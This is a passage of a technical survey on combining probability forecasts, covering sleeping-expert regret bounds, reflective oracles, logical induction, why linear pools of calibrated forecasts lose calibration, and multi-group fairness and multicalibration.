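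Suppose the even bits of a sequence record whether the sun failed to rise (always 0) and the odd bits come from a black box with no known connection to the sun. For some black-box sequences, the predicted probability of a failure on the next day tends to zero, but these errors have an infinite sum, so the daily forecasts together imply that the sun is certain to fail to rise some day. Such sequences are very unusual, since any computable random process has zero probability of producing one.

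The difficulty disappears if the predictor never has to forecast the odd bits. In a variant that Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss, programs receive the odd bits as inputs and predict only the even ones, and the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. But someone must specify in advance which bits are inputs, which is impractical when many incomplete models cover different, overlapping parts of the sequence.

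### Incomplete models as sets of distributions

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents a partial hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that agree with it. The copying rule becomes the set of all distributions under which even bits copy odd ones. Joe's knowledge becomes the set of all distributions that give heads a 60% chance on odd flips. These sets are convex, meaning any weighted average of two members is also a member.

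A set can also express partial knowledge about a single observation. One of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30% of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. An ordinary specialist can't express this, because it must either give a complete forecast or give none.

The forecaster in Kosoy's proof works like a betting market. Its forecast sets the prices of bets on the future, and a countable collection of gamblers bets against it. The bets must vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some prices the gamblers as a group make no net profit, whatever happens. Each gambler can lose only a limited amount, so none can win an unlimited amount from the others.

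Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true. Suppose the model gives one of the sensor's readings a probability of at least 10%, but the forecast gives it 5%. A ticket that pays $1 for that reading costs 5 cents but is worth at least 10 cents on average if the model is true, so the gambler buys it. Because the model is a convex set, such a bet exists whenever the forecast is outside it. If the forecast kept being more than some fixed distance from a true model, that model's gamblers would win an unlimited amount, which the prices are set to prevent.

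The theorem is that for any countable collection of incomplete models, some forecaster converges, with probability one, to every true model in the collection. Several models can be true at once, and an adversary can choose whatever they leave open, even in response to the forecasts. For the copying rule, the forecast probability that the next two bits match tends to one, as does the forecast probability that a pair any fixed number of steps ahead will match.

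The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation the forecaster would need. The forecaster also depends on how far ahead its forecasts are meant to be reliable, which must be chosen in advance.

### Reflective oracles

The "go with the rest" convention suggests a more direct approach, using a hypothesis that follows the copying rule on even bits and repeats the mixture's own forecast on odd bits. If this hypothesis were on the list, the usual regret limit would apply to it.

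In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the reasoner predicts with a mixture of programs but isn't itself one of them. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a string from below, by finding more and more programs that produce the string. But the forecast for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can keep rising and falling with no sign of when they have settled. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that giving every program access to a more powerful deterministic device doesn't help, because the mixture over the more powerful programs is then harder to compute too.

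A *reflective oracle* avoids this. It is an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. Each query specifies a program, a history and a threshold. An example is "Given these bits, is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 50%?" The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If they are equal, it may answer at random.

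The oracle's randomness prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would make the probability zero and always answering "no" would make it one, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the probability is exactly 50%, and in that case a random answer is allowed.

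Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. When a program might never halt, the oracle's answers also determine how to divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so that the two probabilities sum to 1. One of the programs that use the oracle can serve as the predictor for all of them, because it gives every string at least as much probability as their weighted mixture does. Other programs can then look up its forecasts and use them in their own calculations.

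### Comparing the predictor with a partial rule

Kusum's main device is a comparison hypothesis that gives the rule's probability wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies the predictor's forecast everywhere else. A program that uses the oracle can compute this hypothesis, so it is on the list. Its weight is at least 2^−(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description and C is a constant that is the same for every rule.

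The predictor's total log loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most (K + C) ln 2. As in the abstention trick, the copied rounds cancel out, which leaves

Σ (predictor's loss − rule's loss) ≤ (K + C) ln 2, summed over the bits that the rule predicts.

The left side is the awake-round regret, now with every oracle-using program as a possible specialist. The limit holds on any sequence, however the other bits arise. If K + C = 100, the limit is 69 nats. A rule that is always right has no loss, so the predictor's total loss on the bits the rule predicts is at most 69 nats. On those bits, the probability the predictor gives to the correct value converges to one, and its errors have a finite sum, which the normalised mixture can't guarantee.

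Kusum extends the method to rules that give a range of probabilities. The comparison hypothesis then moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest end of the range if it is outside, and copies it otherwise. Suppose a rule says "60% to 80%" and the predictor says 50%. The comparison hypothesis says 60%. If the true probability is somewhere in the range, this change reduces the expected loss by at least 0.020 nats. In general, moving a forecast by a distance d to the edge of a correct range saves at least 2d² nats. The savings can't add up to more than the regret limit, so

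2 E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where dₜ is the distance between the forecast and the range on round t, and K is now the description length of both ends of the range. The expectation can be over any distribution that satisfies the ranges, even an uncomputable one.

If K + C = 100, then on average the forecast misses the range by more than ten percentage points on at most 3,466 rounds, even in an infinite sequence. The bound doesn't limit when those rounds occur, so they could include round one billion if the rule first makes a prediction there.

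A rule that gives exact probabilities, such as Joe's 60%, is a range with equal ends, so the predictor converges to it with probability one. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether the normalised mixture can learn such rules. Kusum's theorem shows that the reflective predictor can, but it doesn't settle the question for the normalised mixture. Another theorem covers events that span several bits, such as "at least one of the next ten bits is a 1". The right side of the inequality then grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits each event spans. In the 100-bit example, it rises from 69 to 721 for events that span ten bits.

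### Calibration on every sequence

Comparing the predictor with a different hypothesis shows that the predictor is calibrated. Suppose events with forecasts between 70% and 80% happened 85% of the time. A hypothesis that slightly raised every forecast in that range would outscore the predictor by a margin that grows without limit, which would contradict the regret bound.

Kusum's proof also implies that the average gap between forecasts and outcomes is at most A/(yW) + y, where y is the size of the adjustment, W is the number of forecasts in the range, and A is the regret limit for the adjusted hypothesis. With A = 69 nats, y = 0.01 and a million forecasts, the gap is at most 1.7 percentage points. As W grows, smaller adjustments bring the limit on the gap towards zero.

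This holds on every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. The range must have soft edges, meaning that forecasts near either end count for less. The same predictor is therefore calibrated and has low awake-round regret, whereas the SBayes bounds guarantee only low regret. But the weights in Kusum's proof depend only on the forecast, so the result doesn't guarantee calibration separately on, say, foggy mornings and clear ones (finite-time algorithms can achieve such separate calibration).

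### Logical induction and the need for feedback

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed the market method that Kosoy later adapted, using it to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the market's probability. Traders buy and sell shares while a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. The traders are reasonably fast programs (their running time grows only polynomially). The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, for instance, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each.

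Traders bet only on the statements they choose, much as specialists predict only on some rounds, but a trader can profit with even less knowledge. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what the statement means. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives each trader a budget, combines all their trades, and searches for prices at which the combined trades can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so the total gain stays below $1.

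The calibration results concern infinite lists of statements that a fast program can write down and the theorem prover will eventually settle. If a fast program selects infinitely many of these statements, by their content or their price, the average gap between price and truth over the selected statements comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, though it can be large in between.

One of their examples shows why. Statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is far too hard to compute in time, so 50 cents is a reasonable price for each. But every new cluster makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the share of statements priced at 50 cents that are true is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most about 10% after a false one.

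Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average gap converges to zero when feedback is good, meaning that a fast program can find out whether each selected statement was true before the market has to price the next one. Kusum's predictor always has this feedback, because it receives each bit before forecasting the next. Many real forecasters don't have it. For example, someone who forecasts 500 races before election night may get most of them wrong in the same direction, and learns of the error too late to correct the other forecasts.

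### What works outside the idealised setting

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't meant for practical use. It is computable but extremely slow, and they prove that no computable function gives the time the market will take to assign high probability to a given provable statement. Such a function would provide a method for deciding which statements are provable, and no such method exists. A reflective oracle is even less practical, because a computer can at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, with no way to detect when they have settled. Kusum's bounds are finite but may also be of little practical use, because they contain the constant C, which depends on the programming language and could be far larger than the description length of any rule of interest.

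The comparison argument also works without an oracle for a finite list of specialists that give ranges. The aggregator can treat each specialist as forecasting the point in its range nearest to the aggregator's own forecast, p. The forecast must equal the weighted average of these adjusted forecasts, and a solution always exists because the average varies continuously with p. If two equally weighted specialists give ranges of 70% to 90% and 20% to 40%, the solution is 55%, halfway between 70% and 40%. Bayesian weighting keeps the regret against each specialist's adjusted forecasts below ln(1/wᵢ), with no unknown constant. With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, on average the forecast misses a correct specialist's range by more than ten percentage points on at most 345 rounds.

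Ranges also give specialists more ways to avoid making a definite prediction. A specialist that always gives "0% to 100%" never loses weight and contributes nothing. A more strategic one could gain weight by giving narrow ranges on easy cases, then widen them whenever a case looked hard.

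## Proofs that averaging calibrated forecasts loses calibration

SBayes and many simpler aggregators output a weighted average of the awake forecasters' probabilities, which statisticians call a *linear pool*. Even if every forecaster is calibrated, their average generally isn't.

### Two forecasters and two coins

Someone flips two fair coins. An event then happens with probability 90% if both land heads, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. Two forecasters know these rules, but each sees only one of the coins. For a forecaster who sees heads, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the probability is halfway between 90% and 50%, which is 70%. A forecaster who sees tails says 30%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not:

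| Coins | Share of rounds | Forecasts | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 70%, 70% | 70% | 90% |
| One of each | 50% | 70%, 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Two tails | 25% | 30%, 30% | 30% | 10% |

When both forecasters say 70%, each has seen a different coin land heads and has allowed for the chance that the other coin landed tails. The average keeps that allowance even though both coins landed heads. If both forecasters had seen the same coin, 70% would have been correct, but the aggregator can't distinguish the two cases because the forecasts are the same in both. Changing the weights can't help on these rounds, even if the forecasters set them by wagering, because any weighted average of 70% and 70% is 70%.

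The average is still more accurate than either forecaster. Its log loss is 0.567 nats per round, compared with 0.611 for each of them. A forecaster who saw both coins would have a log loss of 0.509.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that linear combinations of calibrated experts' distributions for an unknown quantity, such as a temperature, can only reduce calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that for yes-or-no events, a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever the weights are fixed and positive and the forecasts differ at least some of the time. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too cautious.

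For two equally weighted forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the proof takes only a few lines. Let p and q be the forecasts, m their average, and y the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Among the rounds with a given forecast p, a calibrated forecaster's events happen a share p of the time, so E[yp] = E[p²], and likewise E[yq] = E[q²]. Averaging the two equations gives

E[ym] = ½E[p²] + ½E[q²] = E[m²] + ¼E[(p − q)²].

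If m were also calibrated, E[ym] would equal E[m²], so the last term would be zero. That is possible only if the two forecasters always agree. The proof doesn't require their information to be independent.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended these results to any number of forecasters and any real-valued outcome. For each round, they look at the probability that a forecast gave to values up to and including the actual outcome. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance to temperatures of 12°C or less and the temperature was 12°C, this number is 0.3. A calibrated forecaster's numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's number is the weighted average of the forecasters' numbers, and averaging numbers that aren't perfectly correlated reduces the variance. The pool's numbers therefore bunch towards the middle, which means that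 outcomes land in the centre of its distribution too often and the distribution is too wide.

They also proved that if each forecast is the correct probability distribution given that forecaster's own information, and the forecasts sometimes differ, then a linear pool (a weighted average with fixed, positive weights) is never the correct distribution given all the forecasts.

SBayes changes its weights, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. In the two-coin example, each round with one head and one tail multiplies the ratio of the two forecasters' weights by either 7/3 or 3/7, with equal probability. After 1,000 rounds, there is about an 80% chance that one forecaster has more than 99% of the weight. SBayes is then almost calibrated, but only because it has stopped using the other forecaster's coin. When all forecasters are always awake, SBayes can't have a lower total loss than the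 best single forecaster, so in the long run it loses about 0.611 nats per round, which is more than the miscalibrated fixed average loses.

### How disagreement helps accuracy and harms calibration

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows exactly how the gain in accuracy relates to the loss of calibration. The result covers the Brier score and a family of related scores, but not log loss. Whatever the outcome, the pool's loss equals the forecasters' average loss minus D, a measure of their disagreement. For two equally weighted forecasts p and q of a yes-or-no event, D = ¼(p − q)² under the Brier score.

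If the forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly on average, the pool's actual loss is lower than its probabilities imply, by an average of 2D. Disagreement makes the pool's forecasts less confident, which raises the implied loss D above the forecasters' average, while the actual loss falls D below it. In the two-coin example, each forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21 and D averages 0.02, so the pool's actual score is 0.19 but its probabilities imply 0.23.

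An aggregator can measure D before it knows the outcome, but D doesn't show which forecasts to correct. In the two-coin example, the forecasters disagree only on rounds with one head and one tail, where their average is exactly right. All the miscalibration is on the rounds where they agree.

Krüger measured disagreement between two sets of US inflation forecasts made between 1994 and 2024, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model. For the current quarter, disagreement averaged 7% of the loss implied by the equally weighted pool's forecasts. It reached 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020, when the survey respondents knew about the financial crisis and the pandemic before the model's data reflected them. But a pool that does better than the average forecaster can still do worse than the best one. Over the evaluation period,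 the average loss for the current quarter was 1.10 for the survey, 1.47 for the model and 1.19 for the equally weighted pool.

The inflation pools showed no significant sign of miscalibration. In a second study, Krüger pooled ten forecasts of daily exchange rates, each based on a different length of past data. The pools were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound under all three weighting methods, but not for the euro or the yen.

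### When one forecaster is sometimes silent

Now suppose the second forecaster sees its coin on only half the rounds, chosen at random, and gives no forecast on the others. The aggregator averages the forecasts it receives, and it outputs 70% in two situations. On a quarter of all rounds, only the first forecaster gives a forecast and it has seen heads, and the event happens 70% of the time. On an eighth of all rounds, both have seen heads, and the event happens 90% of the time. Overall, when the aggregator outputs 70%, the event happens 77% of the time.

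Raising every pooled forecast of 70% to 77% would make those forecasts calibrated overall, but 77% would be too high when one forecaster contributed and too low when two did. What the pooled number means depends on which forecasters contributed, and a user who sees only the number can't tell which ones did.

Silence can also carry information of its own. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that linear averaging needs every expert to answer every question, whereas human judges may prefer to assess only the events they feel comfortable with. Suppose the second forecaster always sees its coin but speaks only when it lands heads, as a smoke alarm sounds only when it detects smoke. Both forecasters are still calibrated whenever they speak. The table shows how often the pool's "70%" comes true:

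| Second forecaster | First speaks alone | Both speak | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent at random on half the rounds | 70% | 90% | 77% |
| Silent whenever its coin lands tails | 50% | 90% | 70% |

In the second row, the pool's "70%" is correct overall but wrong by 20 percentage points in every round, so a standard calibration check at that forecast would not detect the error. The "go with the rest" convention is right when a forecaster is silent because it hasn't seen its coin, but it discards information when the silence means "tails".

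### Four ways to repair the pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's own repair is the *beta-transformed linear pool*. For a yes-or-no event, its forecast is

p = B(Σ wᵢpᵢ; α, β),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. With α = β = 1 it leaves the average unchanged, and larger equal values push it away from 50%. In the two-coin example, α = β = 5 turns 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%, and leaves 50% alone. The aggregator has to estimate α and β as well as the weights.

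The *spread-adjusted linear pool* is for quantities such as temperature. It narrows or widens each forecaster's distribution around its median before averaging:

G(y) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ((y − μᵢ)/c).

Here μᵢ is forecaster i's median, Fᵢ is its cumulative distribution shifted to have a median of zero, and c is a scale factor to estimate. A value of c below 1 narrows the distributions. Gneiting and Ranjan cite estimates of c from weather forecasting ranging from 0.65 to 1.03.

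Gneiting and Ranjan compared these two repairs in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters, who shared some information but each had a private signal too. They fitted the aggregation parameters on 500 rounds and tested them on another 500. The average log loss was 1.992 for the best single forecaster, 1.922 for the linear pool, 1.892 for the spread-adjusted pool and 1.886 for the beta-transformed pool. More than half of the total improvement over the best single forecaster came from plain averaging.

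*Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds, and *extremising* then multiplies the result by a factor a greater than 1:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

The weights add up to one, and a = 1 gives ordinary logarithmic pooling, which gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than linear pooling does. For example, it combines 50% and 1% into 9%, where the linear pool gives 26%. But it still combines 70% and 70% into 70%, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two coins. Extremising with a = 2.6 does solve it.

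Gneiting and Ranjan give a case where a formula of this kind is exactly right. Two forecasters each see one of two independent, normally distributed signals, and the probability of the event depends on their sum. The correct combination is Φ(w₁Φ⁻¹(p₁) + w₂Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both weights are greater than 1, because each forecaster has moved its probability towards 50% to allow for the signal it can't see. If each signal has a variance of 1, two forecasts of 70% combine into 93%.

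### Why few shared rounds make the repairs hard

The right amount of correction depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The extremising factor a should be 2.6 if the two forecasters see different coins, but 1 if they see the same coin or if only one of them is awake. A factor of 2.6 would turn a lone forecaster's 70% into 90%, which is too high. The beta transform with α = β = 5 would do the same.

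A separate correction for every possible set of awake specialists would solve this, but ten specialists can form 1,023 such sets. One correction for each number of awake specialists would require only ten, though it assumes that every pair of specialists overlaps equally.

The overlap in specialists' information can be estimated only from rounds they share. Suppose each specialist is awake on a random 5% of 10,000 rounds. Each has a record of about 500 rounds, but any two share only about 25, and any three share about one. If two specialists see different coins, they agree on about 12 of their 25 shared rounds, and the outcome should match their prediction on about 11 of those. But if the true rate were only 70%, the outcome would still match on at least 11 of 12 rounds about 9% of the time. Specialists in separate fields have shared no rounds, so nobody can estimate a correction for the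 first round when both are awake.

Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, tested aggregators on a short record. They forecast the date of the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in and around Norway, using a long-range forecast issued on 1 September and a shorter one issued on 30 September. The shorter forecast ends on 15 November, so it gives no information about the timing of later freezes. They estimated the aggregators' parameters from 19 years of past forecasts and outcomes at each place.

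The table gives a loss based on the Brier score for each day. "Corrected" forecasts are ones whose average and spread the researchers had already adjusted to match local temperature records.

| Forecast | Raw inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Historical freeze dates alone | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Long-range forecast | 0.0941 | 0.0748 |
| Linear pool (one parameter) | 0.0837 | 0.0723 |
| Beta-transformed pool (three parameters) | 0.0745 | 0.0760 |
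| Gaussian pool (three parameters) | 0.0772 | 0.0762 |

The Gaussian pool is Cunen and colleagues' own extremising method. It combines cumulative probabilities with the function Φ, as in the formula above, and estimates a weight, a shift and a scale. The three-parameter repairs did better when the inputs had large errors. Once the inputs had been corrected, the simple average did best, and both repairs did worse than the long-range forecast on its own.

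Simulations in the same paper suggest that the amount of data is the reason. With 1,000 years of training data, the repaired pools were at least as accurate as the simple average, and often much better calibrated. With 20 years, the three-parameter repairs overcorrected and became too narrow. If one source was also much less informative than the other, every combination did worse than the better source alone. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), describes the same pattern in forecasts of single numbers, where simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be superior given enough data. When forecasters come and go, there is little evidence about who is better, and Krüger considers equal accuracy a plausible default assumption. Under that assumption, equal weights are the best fixed weights for the scores in Krüger's analysis if every pair of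 forecasters also disagrees by the same amount on average.

### When averaging improves calibration

Averaging makes forecasts more cautious, which helps if the forecasters are overconfident. Suppose two forecasters each say 90% on seeing heads and 10% on seeing tails, but the event happens only 70% of the time when either says 90%. Their average is 90% after two heads, 50% after one and 10% after none. It is perfectly calibrated because the event happens at those rates. Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging would make the average miscalibrated.

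Hora found this effect in real judgments. Equally weighted averages of overconfident experts' forecasts were better calibrated than the individual forecasts, and in data from training exercises most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that overconfidence explains much of the linear pool's practical success.

Specialists can't rely on this benefit, because it depends on several of them being awake at once. When only one of the exaggerating forecasters is awake, the pool outputs its forecast unchanged, so events given a 90% chance happen 70% of the time.

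### Corrections that change over time

A pool's errors can change from round to round, as they do when different specialists wake. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) compares three corrections, all of which reshape the pool's distribution much as the beta transform does. The first stays fixed between occasional refits on the whole record. The second adjusts after every outcome. The third adds a small neural network that uses the shape of the pool's current distribution before the outcome is known.

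In one of their simulations, 20 forecasters alternated between periods of close agreement and periods of wide disagreement. The pool erred in opposite directions in the two kinds of period, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall record, as they did for the pool with the "smoke alarm" forecaster. The fixed correction therefore learned to change almost nothing. The adjusting correction beat the fixed one by 0.07 to 0.09 nats per round, and the version with the network beat the fixed one by 0.09 to 0.12. When disagreement began, the version with the network immediately gained about 0.2 nats per round, while the others gained almost nothing for at least 30 rounds.

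The network succeeds because the pool's shape is visible in advance. The list of awake specialists is too, so a correction could use it in the same way, given enough data. But in simulations where the pool's error never changed, flexibility made both adaptive versions about 0.02 nats per round worse than the fixed correction.

Wu and Griffin also prove that, on average, no such correction can reduce log loss by more than the relative entropy between the actual distribution of the pool's numbers (the ones that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1) and an even spread. Correcting a nearly calibrated pool can therefore reduce log loss only slightly, and errors in estimating the correction can easily increase it by more than that.

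For monthly forecasts of nine exchange rates from 1990 to 2020, the pool was already close to calibrated for most currencies, and no correction significantly improved its log loss. For quarterly US inflation, the pool failed three of the four tests of whether its numbers were spread evenly, while every corrected version passed all four. Even so, a fixed correction with two parameters reduced log loss by only 0.032 nats per quarter, and one with 13 parameters, fitted to at most 150 outcomes, increased it by 0.045. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

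### Zero regret without calibration

The regret bounds for SBayes don't guarantee calibration. Suppose a fair coin is flipped repeatedly. One specialist is awake on odd-numbered flips and another on even-numbered flips, and both always give heads a 90% chance. Only one is awake at a time, so SBayes repeats its forecast. SBayes then has zero regret against each specialist on the rounds when that specialist is awake, yet the coin lands heads only half the time. Adding specialists that always forecast 80% would still leave the combined forecast at 80% or higher, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest forecast in it.

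A combined forecast can have negative regret and still be uncalibrated. In the two-coin example, both forecasters are calibrated and their fixed average is not, yet the average beats each of them by 0.044 nats per round.

Low regret does lead to calibration if the list of specialists includes ones that correct the aggregator's mistakes. Kusum's idealised predictor is calibrated because its list contains every computable adjustment to its own forecasts. A practical aggregator can include a few such adjustments. In the two-coin example, we could add a third specialist that wakes only when both forecasters give 70%, and then forecasts 90%. If all three start with equal weights, SBayes can lose at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats more than the new specialist over all the rounds when that specialist is awake. Forecasting 70% on these rounds loses an average of 0.116 nats more per round than forecasting 90%,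 so on average SBayes can forecast 70% or less on at most nine of them. Someone has to think of each correction in advance, whereas multicalibration algorithms automatically search for the corrections needed across a chosen collection of groups, which could include the rounds on which particular specialists are awake.

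## Proofs of guarantees that hold on every group of cases

A bank that forecasts loan repayments may want accurate forecasts for young applicants, self-employed applicants and applicants from each region. These groups overlap, so the bank can't simply run a separate model for each.

A specialist algorithm can handle overlapping groups if we pair every candidate predictor with every group. Each pair becomes a specialist that is active only for members of its group and uses its predictor's forecast. With 20 predictors and 50 groups, there are 1,000 specialists. By the regret theorem, it then holds for all 50 groups simultaneously that the aggregator's total log loss on the group is at most 6.9 nats above that of the best predictor for that group.

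One forecast can do as well on each of two groups as that group's best model, even when the two models disagree. Suppose model A is best for young applicants and model B is best for self-employed ones. The choice between them matters only for applicants who are both. Each of these applicants adds the same loss to both groups' totals, so whichever model does better on the overlap is better for both groups.

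### Error rates that put groups in conflict

*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) applies this idea to yes-or-no decisions such as loans. A lender has its own decision rule, and each group proposes a rule for its own members. The combined procedure makes nearly as few errors on each group as that group's rule does, and nearly as few overall as the lender's rule does. No group could therefore gain much by setting up its own lender.

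A lender usually learns whether someone would have repaid only if it makes the loan. Blum and Lykouris give three algorithms for this case. One scales exponentially with the number of groups. Another has an error bound that depends on the size of the whole population, which makes it nearly useless for small groups. The last avoids both problems, but its regret grows faster than it should with the size of the group.

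They also proved that, even with unlimited data, sometimes no rule can come close to satisfying every group. This can happen when each group wants a low average of two error rates: the share of its defaulters who get loans and the share of its good borrowers who are refused.

A small example shows why. Twenty applicants belong to both of two groups. Ten of them would repay, but nothing distinguishes those ten from the other ten. The first group's other 90 members would all default, and the second group's other 90 would all repay.

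| Decision on the 20 shared applicants | First group's average error rate | Second group's average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 5% | 50% |
| Refuse all | 50% | 5% |
| Approve half at random | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Refusing a good borrower from the overlap matters much more for the first group, which has only ten good borrowers, than for the second, which has a hundred. No rule gets the error below 27.5% for both groups, although each could have 5% on its own. If we simply counted errors, the groups would not conflict, because every decision about the shared applicants produces ten errors on average for both.

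In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) identified which measures of loss avoid such conflicts. They assume that each individual, considered alone, has a single best prediction. The measure must allow a rule that finds each person's best prediction using only that person's features and outcome probability. Calibration error passes this test because the true probabilities are calibrated on every group. For measures that pass, and that a large enough sample can estimate reliably, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

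### Faster learning from a fixed sample

Many predictors learn from a fixed set of past cases and then stop. Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu showed in 2022 how to use a specialist algorithm in this setting. Their procedure runs the algorithm through the n past cases in order and saves its weights at every step. For a new case, the procedure keeps only the specialists whose groups contain the case, averages each one's saved weights, and picks a predictor at random in proportion to those averages.

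Ignoring constants, the expected loss on a group g then exceeds that of the group's best predictor by at most

√(ln(FG) / (nP(g))),

where F is the number of predictors, G is the number of groups, and P(g) is the share of cases in the group. With 100 predictors, 1,000 groups and 10,000 past cases from the group, the excess is 0.034 for losses between 0 and 1.

Sun and colleagues show when the square root can be dropped, which lowers the excess in this example to about 0.001. Let L be the loss of any weighted mixture of the specialists and L* the loss of the group's best predictor. Their condition is that, over cases in the group,

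E[(L − L*)²] ≤ γ E[L − L*]

for some constant γ. A mixture that is only slightly worse on average must then have nearly the same loss as the best predictor on most cases. This makes it easier to tell good predictors from bad ones, because the random noise in the comparison shrinks along with the difference being measured.

Tosh and Hsu had obtained the faster rate only when each group has a predictor that is perfect on it, and they needed a different algorithm. That case satisfies the new condition with γ = 1, but the condition also covers noisy outcomes. For example, if the best possible classifier for the group is among the candidates, and every case has an outcome probability of at most 40% or at least 60%, then γ = 5. The algorithm doesn't need to be told which groups satisfy the condition, and groups that don't satisfy it keep the slower rate.

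Another sufficient condition is that the group's best predictor beats each alternative by a fixed margin in every region where cases belong to exactly the same groups. Sun and colleagues prove that a margin over the group as a whole isn't enough. A group's best predictor can be worse than another on cases that also belong to a second group, and the learner then has to find out which predictor to use there.

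### One learner for each group

Pairing predictors with groups is impractical when there are infinitely many candidate predictors, such as all linear formulas. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each group a single specialist, which updates its own formula after every case in that group. A specialist algorithm combines the formulas of the groups to which the current case belongs. The regret for a group is its specialist's own regret plus a term that grows with the square root of the group's size.

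They tested this on the medical costs of 1,338 people, with groups based on age, sex, smoking and body mass index. The comparison method fitted one regression to everybody, with group membership as an input. The table shows total squared error, with costs scaled between 0 and 1 and results averaged over ten random orderings.

| Group | People | One regression | One learner per group | Best linear formula in hindsight |
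|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 274 | 5.96 | 2.37 | 0.90 |
| Non-smokers | 1,064 | 7.27 | 6.30 | 5.57 |
| Underweight | 20 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Everyone | 1,338 | 13.23 | 8.67 | 12.10 |

The combined forecasts did better than the best single formula applied to everyone because they mixed different formulas for different people. For smokers, they still did much worse than a formula fitted afterwards to all the smokers' data.

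On census data about the incomes of 49,531 people, total error fell by only 2.4%. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the groups' best formulas were similar, so there was little to gain from separating them.

### Multicalibration

Low regret on every group doesn't make forecasts calibrated on every group, as the specialists who gave a fair coin a 90% chance of heads showed. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defined the stronger property directly. Let xᵢ be the forecast for case i and pᵢ the true probability. For a group S and a forecast level v, take all the cases in S with xᵢ = v. The forecasts are *α-calibrated* on S if, for every v,

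|average of pᵢ − v over these cases| ≤ α,

after leaving out at most a share α of the group. They are *α-multicalibrated* on a collection of groups if this holds for every group in it.

The algorithm starts by forecasting 50% for every case. It then searches for a cell (the cases in one group at one forecast level) where the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, and shifts all the forecasts in that cell by the difference. It repeats this until every sufficiently large cell is within the tolerance.

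Suppose four kinds of morning are equally common, and the last row of the table below gives the probability that a flight leaves on time on each kind. The groups are foggy mornings, winter mornings and all mornings.

| Shift | Foggy winter | Foggy summer | Clear winter | Clear summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Foggy mornings at 50% move to 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
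| Winter mornings at 40% move to 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Winter mornings at 50% move to 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Foggy mornings at 40% move to 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All mornings at 50% move to 90% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| True probability | 20% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

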